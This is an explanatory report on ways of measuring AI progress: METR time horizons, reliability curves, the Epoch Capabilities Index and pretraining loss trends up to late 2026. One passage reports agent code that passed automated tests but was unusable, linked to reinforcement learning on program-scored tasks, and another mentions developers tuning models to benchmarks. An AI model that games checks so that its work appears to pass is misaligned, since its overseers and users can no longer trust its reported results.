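Witkin also suspects that models have memorized answers, since about a third of HCAST tasks have public solutions. But when METR left out the public tasks, most models' horizons hardly dropped, which suggests that memorization hadn't inflated the results generally.

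### Clean tasks and messy work

The tasks in the suite are tidier than most jobs. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 properties that make real work messy, such as a limited resource the agent can use up, a mistake it cannot undo, or surroundings that change while it works. Two contractors and a researcher then marked which of these properties were present in each HCAST and RE-Bench task. The tasks had 3.2 of the properties on average and 8 at most. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

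Agents did worse on messy tasks than task length alone would predict. Their success rate was about 8 percentage points lower for each additional property that made a task messy. If that pattern continued, their success rate on a task with nine of these properties would be 47 points lower than on a task of the same length and average messiness, though no task in the data was that messy. The researchers chose properties they expected to trouble current models, which probably exaggerates the penalty.

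Progress showed no sign of being slower on messy tasks. Among tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier half and the tidier half. Witkin would have made the messier half the headline result, because no model succeeded on more than 30% of its tasks. But messy tasks also tend to be long, so length explains some of that low score.

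Even a realistic task can give a misleading result if only a program checks the work. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an experiment with 18 real issues from two large open-source projects, which had taken the maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them without seeing the maintainers' tests. It passed all of an issue's tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). That is about the expected rate for a model with a one-hour time horizon, so the issues were not unusually hard.

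METR's researchers then read 15 of the agent's submissions, one per issue, and found none that a maintainer could accept as it stood. They estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to fix a submission. For submissions that had passed the tests, the average was still 26 minutes, about a third of the time the maintainer had taken to do the whole job.

| Problem found | In the 11 submissions that failed the tests | In the 4 that passed |
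|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other weaknesses in the code | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests indicated little more than that the code did its main job. Reinforcement learning may be part of the reason, because it works best on tasks that a program can score, and developers train heavily on those tasks.

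The experiment was small enough that an agent with a true success rate of 20% would fail all 15 reviews about one time in 28. Both projects have stricter standards than most software, and METR used a basic scaffold. The experiment shows a gap between passing tests and being usable, but it tested only one model, so it can't show whether the gap is closing. METR thought the softer skills could be improving just as fast from a lower starting point, since the agents made partial progress on them.

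### Other domains

Most of METR's tasks involve software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates time horizons on nine existing benchmarks from published scores. Where only an overall score was available, the paper assumes that success falls with task length as steeply as it does on METR's own suite, and finds the horizon that would produce that score.

| Domain | 50% horizon, early to mid-2025 | Doubling time |
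|---|---|---|
| Software, maths contests, science questions | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Operating websites and desktop programs | 40–100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | measured by a different method | about 20 months |

So the growth rate on METR's suite was not peculiar to its tasks, but the length of the horizon varied widely between kinds of task. A horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind, or almost two years at one doubling every four months. Difficulty using the mouse may explain some of this gap. On OSWorld, a test of desktop work, inaccurate clicks accounted for 75% of the failures its developers examined. Physical work can lag further still. METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

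In some domains a time horizon means little. Models did only slightly worse on questions about long videos than about short ones, perhaps because a longer video doesn't add steps to answering the question. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it, and METR does not know why.

These estimates are rough. Many of the benchmarks lack measured human times, and people tend to build benchmarks in areas where they expect AI to improve soon. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that are mostly missing from the benchmarks. For forecasts of automated AI research, the skill at which AI improves most slowly may matter most, because people will have to keep doing whatever part of the research AI can't.

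### Reliability

METR notes that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, for instance where errors are costly or hard to spot. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple rule for converting one success rate into another. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon *h* as the half-life:

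P(success) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Under Ord's rule, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The rule would hold if a task were a long chain of steps and the agent could not recover from failing any of them. If *h* is the horizon at 50% success, the horizon at a success rate *p* is *h* × ln *p* / ln 0.5, which is 0.32 × *h* at 80% and about *h*/70 at 99%.

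Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which Ord's rule predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR measured 15. Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 719 minutes, from which the rule predicts an 80% horizon of 232 minutes, but METR's estimate is roughly 70, a tenth of the 50% horizon. Part of this gap comes from the few failures on very easy tasks, which flatten METR's curve. Without them, the 80% horizon was roughly a quarter of the 50% horizon, much closer to the roughly one third that Ord's rule predicts.

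Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to change as a task goes on:

P(success) = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^κ)

If κ is 1, this is Ord's rule. If κ is below 1, an agent that has survived so far becomes less and less likely to fail in the next minute. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and 0.37 for people. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted that the constant rate was probably wrong and gave a typical κ of about 0.6. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, the two versions work out as follows:

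| Success rate required | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 31 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |

For the same 50% horizon, a falling failure rate means a lower chance of success on short tasks and a higher chance on long ones than a constant rate would. This favours people over agents on the longest tasks. If an agent with κ = 0.6 and a person with κ = 0.37 had the same 50% horizon, then on a task four times as long the agent would succeed 20% of the time and the person 31%. Ord had already pointed out that mixing people of different ability, or tasks of different difficulty, produces a falling average rate even if the rate is constant in each case, so the difference does not necessarily mean that people are better at catching their own mistakes.

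Nobody knows the 99% horizons. According to Ord, the Weibull curve gives 99% horizons about a twentieth as long as METR's logistic curve does, but Hamilton compared the two curves on 14 models and found that each fitted better for seven. To measure a 99% horizon directly, METR would need about 300 very different tasks at each length, and far fewer than 1% of them could be faulty.

This affects the level of the trend more than its slope. Hamilton found little change in κ as models improved, and if κ stays constant, the horizons at all reliability levels double at the same rate. Requiring higher reliability then delays when models reach a given horizon. A tenfold gap between the 80% and 50% horizons is 3.3 doublings, or about two years at a seven-month doubling time and a little over one year at a four-month doubling time.

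### A built-in upward bend

A steepening horizon trend would not by itself show that AI has begun to speed up its own development, because there is reason to expect the trend to steepen anyway. Kwa and colleagues argue that horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially if anyone is to build an AI that can do everything human experts do, and this argument holds even if people do all the research.

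Planned Obsolescence suggests how an agent's measured time horizon could jump from weeks to years after a modest improvement in the agent itself. Several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, because each step depends on the one before. But they can divide up a month's work on an online shop, with one person building the checkout while another builds the inventory page. Projects that take years of labour nearly always consist of smaller ones. An agent that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might therefore cope with projects of almost any size, provided that other agents divided up the work and kept good records.

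Planned Obsolescence doubts that dividing long projects into smaller tasks will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. Cunningham has proposed rating tasks by how long a large team would need instead of one person. The two times are nearly the same for tasks of up to about 20 hours, so the trend would begin to bend roughly where the Time Horizon 1.1 suite runs out of tasks.

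Requiring the same success rate at every task length may also hide progress. People fail more often on longer tasks too, so an agent could match them on very long tasks while succeeding well under half the time. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that METR's fixed success rates probably understate the pace towards human level. Using a stronger human baseline moved its estimate of when models would reach that level only from early to late 2026.

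How sharp the bend would be is very uncertain. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the doublings add up to 7/(1 − 0.9) = 70 months, at which point the horizon is infinite. If each takes 5% less time, the total is 140 months. Yet the first three doublings would take 7, 6.3 and 5.7 months in the first case and 7, 6.7 and 6.3 in the second, and METR's intervals are much too wide to tell the two cases apart. METR points out that changing a parameter of this kind in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, can move the predicted arrival of fully automated coding anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

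The doubling time on a time-horizon chart could shorten because AI is helping with AI research or because long tasks are easier than their length suggests. The chart would look the same in either case.

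## Indices that pool many benchmarks

A typical benchmark saturates within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) outlasts individual benchmarks by combining tests of different difficulty into one scale, much as chess ratings rank players who have never met. The method came out of a project with Google DeepMind researchers, in which Epoch AI pooled existing scores from about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. It did not require data on how long tasks take humans.

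### One scale from overlapping tests

The index gives every model a capability *C*. It gives every benchmark a difficulty *D* and a discrimination α, which determines how sharply scores rise as models improve. The score that Epoch AI expects is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The curve has the same S shape as METR's. (Epoch AI calls α the benchmark's slope. "Discrimination" is the usual name in test theory and avoids confusion with the slope of a trend.)

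Take two tests with a discrimination of 0.1, one with a difficulty of 140 and one of 180:

| Model's capability | Score on the easier test | Score on the harder test |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 73% | 5% |
| 160 | 88% | 12% |

The same ten-point gain in capability adds 15 percentage points to the score on the easier test and 7 on the harder one. In both cases, the odds of success rise by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7.

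Epoch AI estimates the models' capabilities and the tests' difficulties from the scores. Suppose that model A scored 73% on the easier test and 5% on the harder one, while model B took only the harder one and scored 12%. A's scores imply that the tests differ in difficulty by 40 points, and B's score implies that B is ten points more capable than A. B should therefore score 88% on the easier test. This example treats the discriminations as known, but Epoch AI estimates them too, using many models.

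Real scores on three mathematics benchmarks illustrate the chain. GSM8K consists of school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME imitates an American competition for strong school students, and FrontierMath includes problems up to research level.

| Model | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 98 | 17% | | |
| Llama 2-70B | 117 | 70% | | |
| GPT-4 | 126 | 92% | 1% | |
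| o3-mini | 140 | | 77% | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 150 | | 91% | 27% |

No model in the table has a score on both GSM8K and FrontierMath, but GPT-4 links the first two tests and o3-mini links the last two. GPT-4's link is weak because its scores of 92% and 1% both lie near the flat ends of the curve. The comparison between old and new models therefore depends heavily on other benchmarks in the pool.

Two equally hard benchmarks can also differ in how quickly scores rise as models improve. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their discriminations are 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. If the frontier gains 14 points a year, that takes two and a half years on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI. A sudden jump on a single benchmark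 can therefore come from the benchmark's steep curve, even if the model is not unusual.

Real scores scatter around the curve. Epoch AI allows each benchmark its own amount of noise and uses a Bayesian model to estimate all the unknowns together, with a range of plausible values for each. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) presents better-justified uncertainty as a main benefit of this approach. An AI model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index. The fit doesn't use release dates, developers or compute, so the method does not assume a smooth trend in the results.

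Each new result shifts the whole fit slightly, so a model's ECI can change without anyone retesting the model. Epoch AI listed GPT-5.2 at 152.0 in one table and at 153.3 in a later one.

### What a point means

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the interval for any other model describes its position relative to those two. Setting them at 0 and 100 instead would make every gap five times as large, and the frontier would be gaining 70 points a year instead of 14. *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that a slope is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other slopes. An increase from 6 to 14 points a year is a 2.3-fold speed-up, and that ratio would be the same with any anchors.

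At the index's launch, a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon. By that conversion, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or one about every 130 days, close to METR's doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023.

The match is less impressive than it looks. Epoch AI got the 5-point rate by comparing the two measures in the first place, so they were bound to agree for a while. Nor has the rate been constant. Combining Epoch AI's scores with METR's estimates from early 2026 gives roughly the following:

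| Models compared | Horizon | ECI points gained | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 3.5 to about 30 minutes | 8.1 | 2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) to GPT-5 | about 30 minutes to 3.6 hours | 15.7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6 to 12 hours | 5.0 | 2.9 |

The first row covers Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. Doubling the horizon there took half as many ECI points as in the next row. The ECI doesn't use human times, so this is separate evidence that the flat stretch is real. The last row depends on Opus 4.6's very uncertain horizon.

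Over the whole period, each doubling of the time horizon corresponded to an average gain of 3.7 points. At 3.7 to 5.5 points per doubling, a slope of 14 points a year corresponds to a doubling time of 3.2 to 4.7 months. METR's latest figure of 3.6 months is within that range, and the old seven-month trend is well outside it.

### The break in 2024

An Epoch AI analysis of models up to the end of 2025 found that the best ECI score had grown almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two before. The analysis dated this 90% acceleration to April 2024. METR's time horizon showed a smaller acceleration of 40% in October 2024.

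Epoch AI's April 2026 comparison of four measures tested this more thoroughly. The three that had sped up were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index built from several maths benchmarks. Epoch AI judged eight kinds of curve by how far their predictions missed the scores of the next six months. It prepared the data in four ways because a burst of new releases can look like faster progress.

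Separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best overall on these three, but some other upward-bending curves did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. On the fourth measure, an index built from WeirdML, a single straight line did best. That benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which is not what developers have been training for. But it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could have missed a real break.

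Epoch AI has since estimated growth at 14 points a year for the frontier since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, and 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Reasoning models also had an immediate lead. In December 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7, which was 7.5 points above the best non-reasoning model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 135.2. At 6 points a year, that gap is 15 months of progress. This jump may be why the break falls in April in one analysis and in September in another. If the two lines of a fit have to meet, the steeper one must start before the jump to pass through the middle of it.

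"Reasoning" is shorthand for several changes that came within a few months of each other. Developers let models use more compute while answering, trained them more heavily with reinforcement learning, and had them write out their reasoning before the answer. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the boost would be temporary and that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on compute. The ECI's growth had not slowed by November 2026.

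The frontier combines several companies, and they did not all speed up together. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argues that the 2024 break was really OpenAI's, and that Anthropic had a break of its own in late 2025. Epoch AI's scores, compared from end to end, give some support to this:

| Company | Models compared | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 to GPT-4o (March 2023 to August 2024) | 2 |
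| OpenAI | o1-mini to GPT-5.5 Pro (September 2024 to April 2026) | 16 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (July 2023 to June 2024) | 11 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (June 2024 to September 2025) | 13 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 (September 2025 to June 2026) | 22 |

The last figure is sensitive to which model ends the comparison. It falls to 16 if the comparison stops at Claude Opus 4.8, which came out twelve days before Fable 5.

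nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's break is the same reasoning boost arriving a year late, in which case it would be no evidence that AI has begun to speed up research. One difficulty is that Anthropic already had a reasoning model in February 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 7.5 points more than its predecessor, after which the company's best score rose by only about 9 points a year until September. The explanation works if Anthropic scaled up its reinforcement learning much later than OpenAI did. That is possible, but nobody can tell from the ECI.

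### The frontier in November 2026

Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026 (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8). In November, Epoch AI reported in its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, compared with 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. About a week later, it reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

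Fable 5.2 scored 174. A straight line through the record-setting reasoning models up to June would have reached about 168 by its release, so the frontier is about five months ahead of the trend. Noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because two companies reached this level and the interval for a single frontier model is usually about three points either way. It is too early to tell whether the slope has steepened, since a one-off jump would also have produced this score.

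Epoch AI had hoped the index could give early warning of such a change. In simulations, Epoch AI reliably detected when the pace of progress doubled within two to three months of the change. Detection will probably take longer with real data. Three months after a doubling from 14 to 28 points a year, the frontier would be 3.5 points above its previous trend, hardly more than the uncertainty in one model's score. The simulations also assumed a single clean break, whereas a real acceleration may be gradual.

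### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, the AECI. Most of the scores come from internal benchmarks, which Todd thinks probably outnumber Epoch AI's. The AECI also includes models the company has not released.

Anthropic can write harder private tests as its models improve, and private tests are less likely to leak into training data. Including unreleased models also removes a delay, because the public ECI dates a model from its release. A company that keeps a strong model to itself for six months therefore appears to make no progress during that time.

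Outsiders can't check the AECI. Epoch AI publishes its scores, so anyone can split the public trend by company or refit it with a different formula. Anthropic both chooses the AECI's tests and trains the models being tested. Even if it never trains on those tests, researchers who look at the same scores every week will tend to keep the changes that raise them. The two indices also use different tests, so a point on one need not equal a point on the other, but comparing the AECI's slope before and after a given date still makes sense.

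As nostalgebraist points out, Anthropic's recent speed-up is also visible in the ordinary ECI, so the case for a break in the trend does not depend entirely on private data.

### METR's November update and the MCI

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, covers publicly available models and focuses on abilities that matter for AI research. Besides the time horizon, it reports the METR Capability Index (MCI), METR's counterpart to the ECI. METR estimates the MCI with a separate statistical model. Both indices let models vary how many output tokens they use, tokens being the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The MCI's name and the detail about output tokens come from Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article about a later METR note.

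The update's open-ended tasks require judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

These results are a reason not to treat the ECI as a measure of everything a researcher does. Choosing a research direction, for instance, is harder to train with reinforcement learning than coding or maths. But a result of zero useful evaluations doesn't show how fast models are improving. GPT-3 failed every long task in METR's original suite, and within a few years its successors could solve many of them.

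### Objections to a single scale

The spacing of ECI scores comes partly from the formula. Lewis compares this with IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. If every benchmark had a discrimination of 0.1, one could replace each capability *C* with e^(0.1*C*), rewrite the formula to match, and predict exactly the same benchmark scores. The ranking of models would stay the same, but a steady gain of 14 points a year would become fourfold growth every year. Benchmark scores alone therefore can't show whether capability is growing linearly or exponentially. Epoch AI's credible intervals don't include this uncertainty, because Epoch AI calculates them with the formula fixed.

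A sharp break is much more robust to the choice of scale than a difference between two long periods. Smoothly stretching the scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after the break by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. The ratio between two long periods can change, because the later models occupy a different part of the scale, which the formula may have stretched more. The sudden change with the first reasoning models is therefore better established than the 90% figure, which compares whole periods of about two years.

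A single number also hides differences between skills. Epoch AI calls the assumption that one number can capture a model's ability over-simplified, and a highly specialised model can score poorly on the ECI despite being excellent in its field. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a maths index of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on maths tests as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. Because Epoch AI scales these indices to match the general one, they show which models are relatively good at maths, but not whether AI as a whole is better at maths than at programming.

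A change in the mix of benchmarks can distort an index's trend. If developers put most of their effort into programming and programming tests make up more of the pool, the index can steepen while other skills improve at their old pace. Epoch AI acknowledges that the three measures that show an acceleration are concentrated in programming and maths, and that the acceleration may be less general than it looks.

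Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests, or publish only their best results. Epoch AI tries to limit selective reporting by running its own evaluations and collecting scores from independent leaderboards, which publish results whether or not they are good. Tuning is harder to correct for. There is some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tune more, so those models may be further behind than they appear on the index. If all developers tuned to the same extent every year, scores would be too high but the slope would be about right. The slope would be too steep if tuning had increased, for instance because reinforcement learning made it easier.

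The ECI and the time horizon both sped up in 2024, but Lewis's most serious objection is that a shared quirk of measurement could have caused both accelerations. People choose benchmarks with current models in mind, and developers then work on the skills that popular benchmarks test. Epoch AI's four measures overlap even more directly, because FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME contribute to both the ECI and the maths index. The accelerations in three of those four measures therefore count as fewer than three independent findings. They are good evidence that AI began improving faster at work with checkable answers, but weak evidence about other work.

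The same problem arose in 2026. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall several times faster early in the year, but neither the ECI nor the MCI shows a break at that time. In the METR note that Techkoll describes, Kinniment and two co-authors suggest that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores even if the base model's loss hardly changes, and the balance between these two kinds of progress has varied among OpenAI's models. If the hypothesis is right, both indices mix the two kinds, and a break in one kind could be missing from both indices for the same reason.

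## Effective compute and training loss

Effective compute and pretraining loss measure an earlier stage of development than capability indices, which measure finished models. In this earlier stage, a developer uses computing power and research to produce a base model. Neither measure needs test questions, so neither saturates the way a benchmark does, but both leave out much of what happens to a model after pretraining.

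### Multiplying compute by efficiency

The definition of effective compute amounts to a simple product:

effective compute = training compute × multiplier₁ × multiplier₂ × …

Suppose a developer increases its training compute fourfold in a year, and its researchers find methods that need a third as much compute for the same result. Effective compute then grows 4 × 3 = 12-fold. The factors multiply because the better methods make all of the compute three times as effective, including the compute added that year. A second year like the first would bring the total to 144-fold.

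The contributions add up on a logarithmic scale, so we can calculate each one's share of the growth. In this example, compute accounts for 56% and better methods for 44%. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that the real share of better methods is higher, perhaps 60% or 80% of AI progress, and that larger training runs and spending on data account for the rest.

Compute multipliers from different methods cannot always be multiplied together. Two methods that each halve the compute needed may together reduce it by less than three quarters if both fix the same weakness, so a developer has to test them in combination.

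### How people estimate efficiency

The most direct way to measure the compute multiplier from better training methods is to train models with the old and new methods and compare the compute each needs to reach the same loss. If the old methods need 8 × 10^21 operations and the new ones 2 × 10^21, the multiplier is 4. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible, works on the same principle. Frontier developers make such comparisons privately, so outsiders usually compare models at equal capability instead.

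In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the December 2025 paper behind the ECI's method, Ho and colleagues combined frontier models' capability scores with data on training compute to estimate how much of the improvement came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. According to Epoch AI's summary, they found that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year.

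A simplified calculation shows why such an estimate is uncertain. Suppose that the frontier gains 14 index points a year while training compute grows fourfold, and that ten times the compute is worth 10 points. Fourfold growth is 0.6 of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale, so it explains 6 of the points. Better methods must explain the other 8, which makes them worth 10^0.8, or 6.3 times, the compute. The answer changes a lot with the assumed value of compute:

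| Points that tenfold compute is worth | Points from fourfold compute | Points left for better methods | Implied efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.2 | 9.8 | 25-fold |
| 10 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.3-fold |
| 14 | 8.4 | 5.6 | 2.5-fold |

The effect of compute is hard to isolate because developers tend to adopt better methods and larger training runs at the same time. The sixfold figure is best read as a rough central estimate.

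The compute figures are uncertain too. Most developers keep them secret, and outsiders had overestimated Anthropic's. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports. That total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Anyone who overestimates a new model's compute will underestimate the efficiency of its methods. For example, if the model used only a quarter of the assumed compute, an estimated efficiency gain of sixfold a year over two years should be 12-fold a year. The disclosure shows how wrong such inputs can be, but it does not directly correct Ho and colleagues' figure, because their data end in November 2025.

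The disclosure matters for regulation because California's and New York's frontier AI laws use a threshold of 10^26 operations. McCandlish argues that this threshold can miss capable models, and since June Anthropic has recommended 10^25. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's figures, Kaplan thinks a developer could perhaps stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any single run. The developer would still need a great deal of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

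backslashN worries that this undermines proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. Vladimir Nesov, replying to that post, points out that "most" models leaves room for the largest ones, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, to have used more. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods discovered since then have a combined multiplier of about 3. Matching Fable 5 would now take 10^26 operations, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more. These are guesses, but they show how a compute limit loosens as methods improve. At sixfold a year, a limit of 10^26 would within a year allow models that had needed 6 × 10^26.

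### Where the concept breaks down

A compute multiplier can change with scale. Suppose a new method has a multiplier of 2 in runs of 10^22 operations, and the multiplier doubles with every hundredfold increase in compute. It is then 4 at 10^24 and 8 at 10^26. A researcher who tested the method only at 10^22 would underestimate its multiplier at the frontier by a factor of four. Other methods help small models but not large ones. Results from contests such as the NanoGPT speedrun, which uses a model with 124 million parameters, are therefore weak evidence about frontier training.

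This also makes compute and efficiency harder to separate. If a method helps only in large runs, the gain requires both the method and the compute, and there is no unique way to divide it between them.

Reinforcement learning fits even less well with the concept of effective compute, which assumes that enough extra compute could have produced the same model with the old methods. Reinforcement learning takes place after pretraining, so it appears to contribute nothing when models are compared at equal loss. When they are compared at equal capability, its multiplier depends on the skill. It might be modest for recalling facts and enormous for long mathematical problems, where perhaps no practical amount of extra pretraining would have done as well.

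### Pretraining loss and its scaling law

To measure pretraining loss, a developer takes text that the base model has not seen and records the probability the model gave to each token that came next. The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of this probability. It is 0 if the model gave the correct token a 100% chance, 0.69 for a 50% chance and 2.3 for a 10% chance. Pretraining loss is the average of these token losses over the whole text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so log-perplexity is another name for the loss. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, which is as much uncertainty as a coin toss at every token.

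Loss falls with compute roughly according to a power law:

*L* = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−α)

Here *C* is compute and *E* is the irreducible loss, which no model could remove because the text is not fully predictable. For instance, a programmer's choice of a variable name is partly arbitrary. *A* and α depend on the text and the training methods.

When the exponent α is small, the reducible part of the loss falls slowly as compute grows. If α is 0.05, ten times the compute cuts it by only 11%. Starting from a reducible loss of 0.40, three successive tenfold increases would lower it by 0.043, 0.039 and 0.035. If effective compute grows exponentially at a steady rate, the loss curve should therefore slowly flatten.

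### OpenAI's loss curve

Pachocki's November 2026 post gives the loss OpenAI measured for 13 of its base models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of code from its own codebase. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The loss then changed little. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had a similar loss to GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. The main exception was the larger GPT-4.5, at 0.876. In 2026 the loss dropped quickly, to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model in November.

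Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomes the data as rare evidence from a closed lab that pretraining is still improving. Mowshowitz reads the flat years as a sign that almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from reasoning and other post-training.

Cotra and Denain found a 7.1-fold steepening after February 2026 in a fit that excludes the unreleased model. The figure depends on how one draws the lines, and other reasonable fits give about 4-fold to 10-fold, according to Techkoll.

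Under the scaling law, a sevenfold change would be strange if it came only from steady growth in effective compute. For loss to fall 7.1 times as fast, the logarithm of effective compute has to grow at least 7.1 times as fast, whatever the values of *A* and α. If effective compute had been doubling every year, it would now have to grow at least 2^7.1, or 137-fold, a year. If it had been tripling, it would have to grow at least about 2,400-fold. Either the effective compute behind OpenAI's base models grew very slowly before 2026, or something other than steady growth produced the drop.

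### Delayed gains, AI help or a measurement error

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI released about two years of delayed gains at once. It was widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. That is close to METR's February break. OpenAI would then have had better methods that people had developed at an ordinary pace, along with a stock of compute that its pretraining runs had not yet used. By gw's estimate, five to six months passed between Spud and the base model behind GPT-6.2 Astra, which leaves time for further large runs of three to four months each, if they overlapped. gw does not insist that this account is true, but considers it the default explanation and criticizes METR for leaving it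 out.

The numbers are consistent with this account. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.23 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, which took four years or a little more, so the average drop was roughly 0.055 a year. At that pace, a two-year delay would leave 0.11 to recover. At METR's steeper slope of 0.156 a year, the loss fell by about 0.12 between February and November 2026, so the delayed gains could account for almost all of that drop. But the average pace includes the 2026 drop, so this shows only that the explanation is possible.

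AI could also have helped, and the two explanations are compatible, since AI tools might have helped OpenAI fix its pretraining problems. But Pachocki thinks an avalanche of pretraining discoveries like the one in mathematics could conceivably come as soon as 2027, so even at OpenAI the main effect of AI on pretraining may still be ahead. The loss should soon go back to falling more slowly if OpenAI was only catching up, but should keep falling quickly if AI is driving a self-reinforcing process. The unreleased November model's loss was 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's, which suggests that OpenAI had not finished catching up or that catching up was not the whole explanation.

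Part of the break could be a measurement error. GPT-4o divides text into tokens using a larger vocabulary than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 do, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. Tokens from a larger vocabulary tend to be longer and harder to predict. If two equally good models have a total loss of 225 on the same passage, one that divides it into 250 tokens has an average loss of 0.90 per token, while one that divides it into 240 has an average of 0.94. Without a correction, the change in vocabulary would hide some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the trend before 2026 look flatter than it was. It could not explain the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its vocabulary again.

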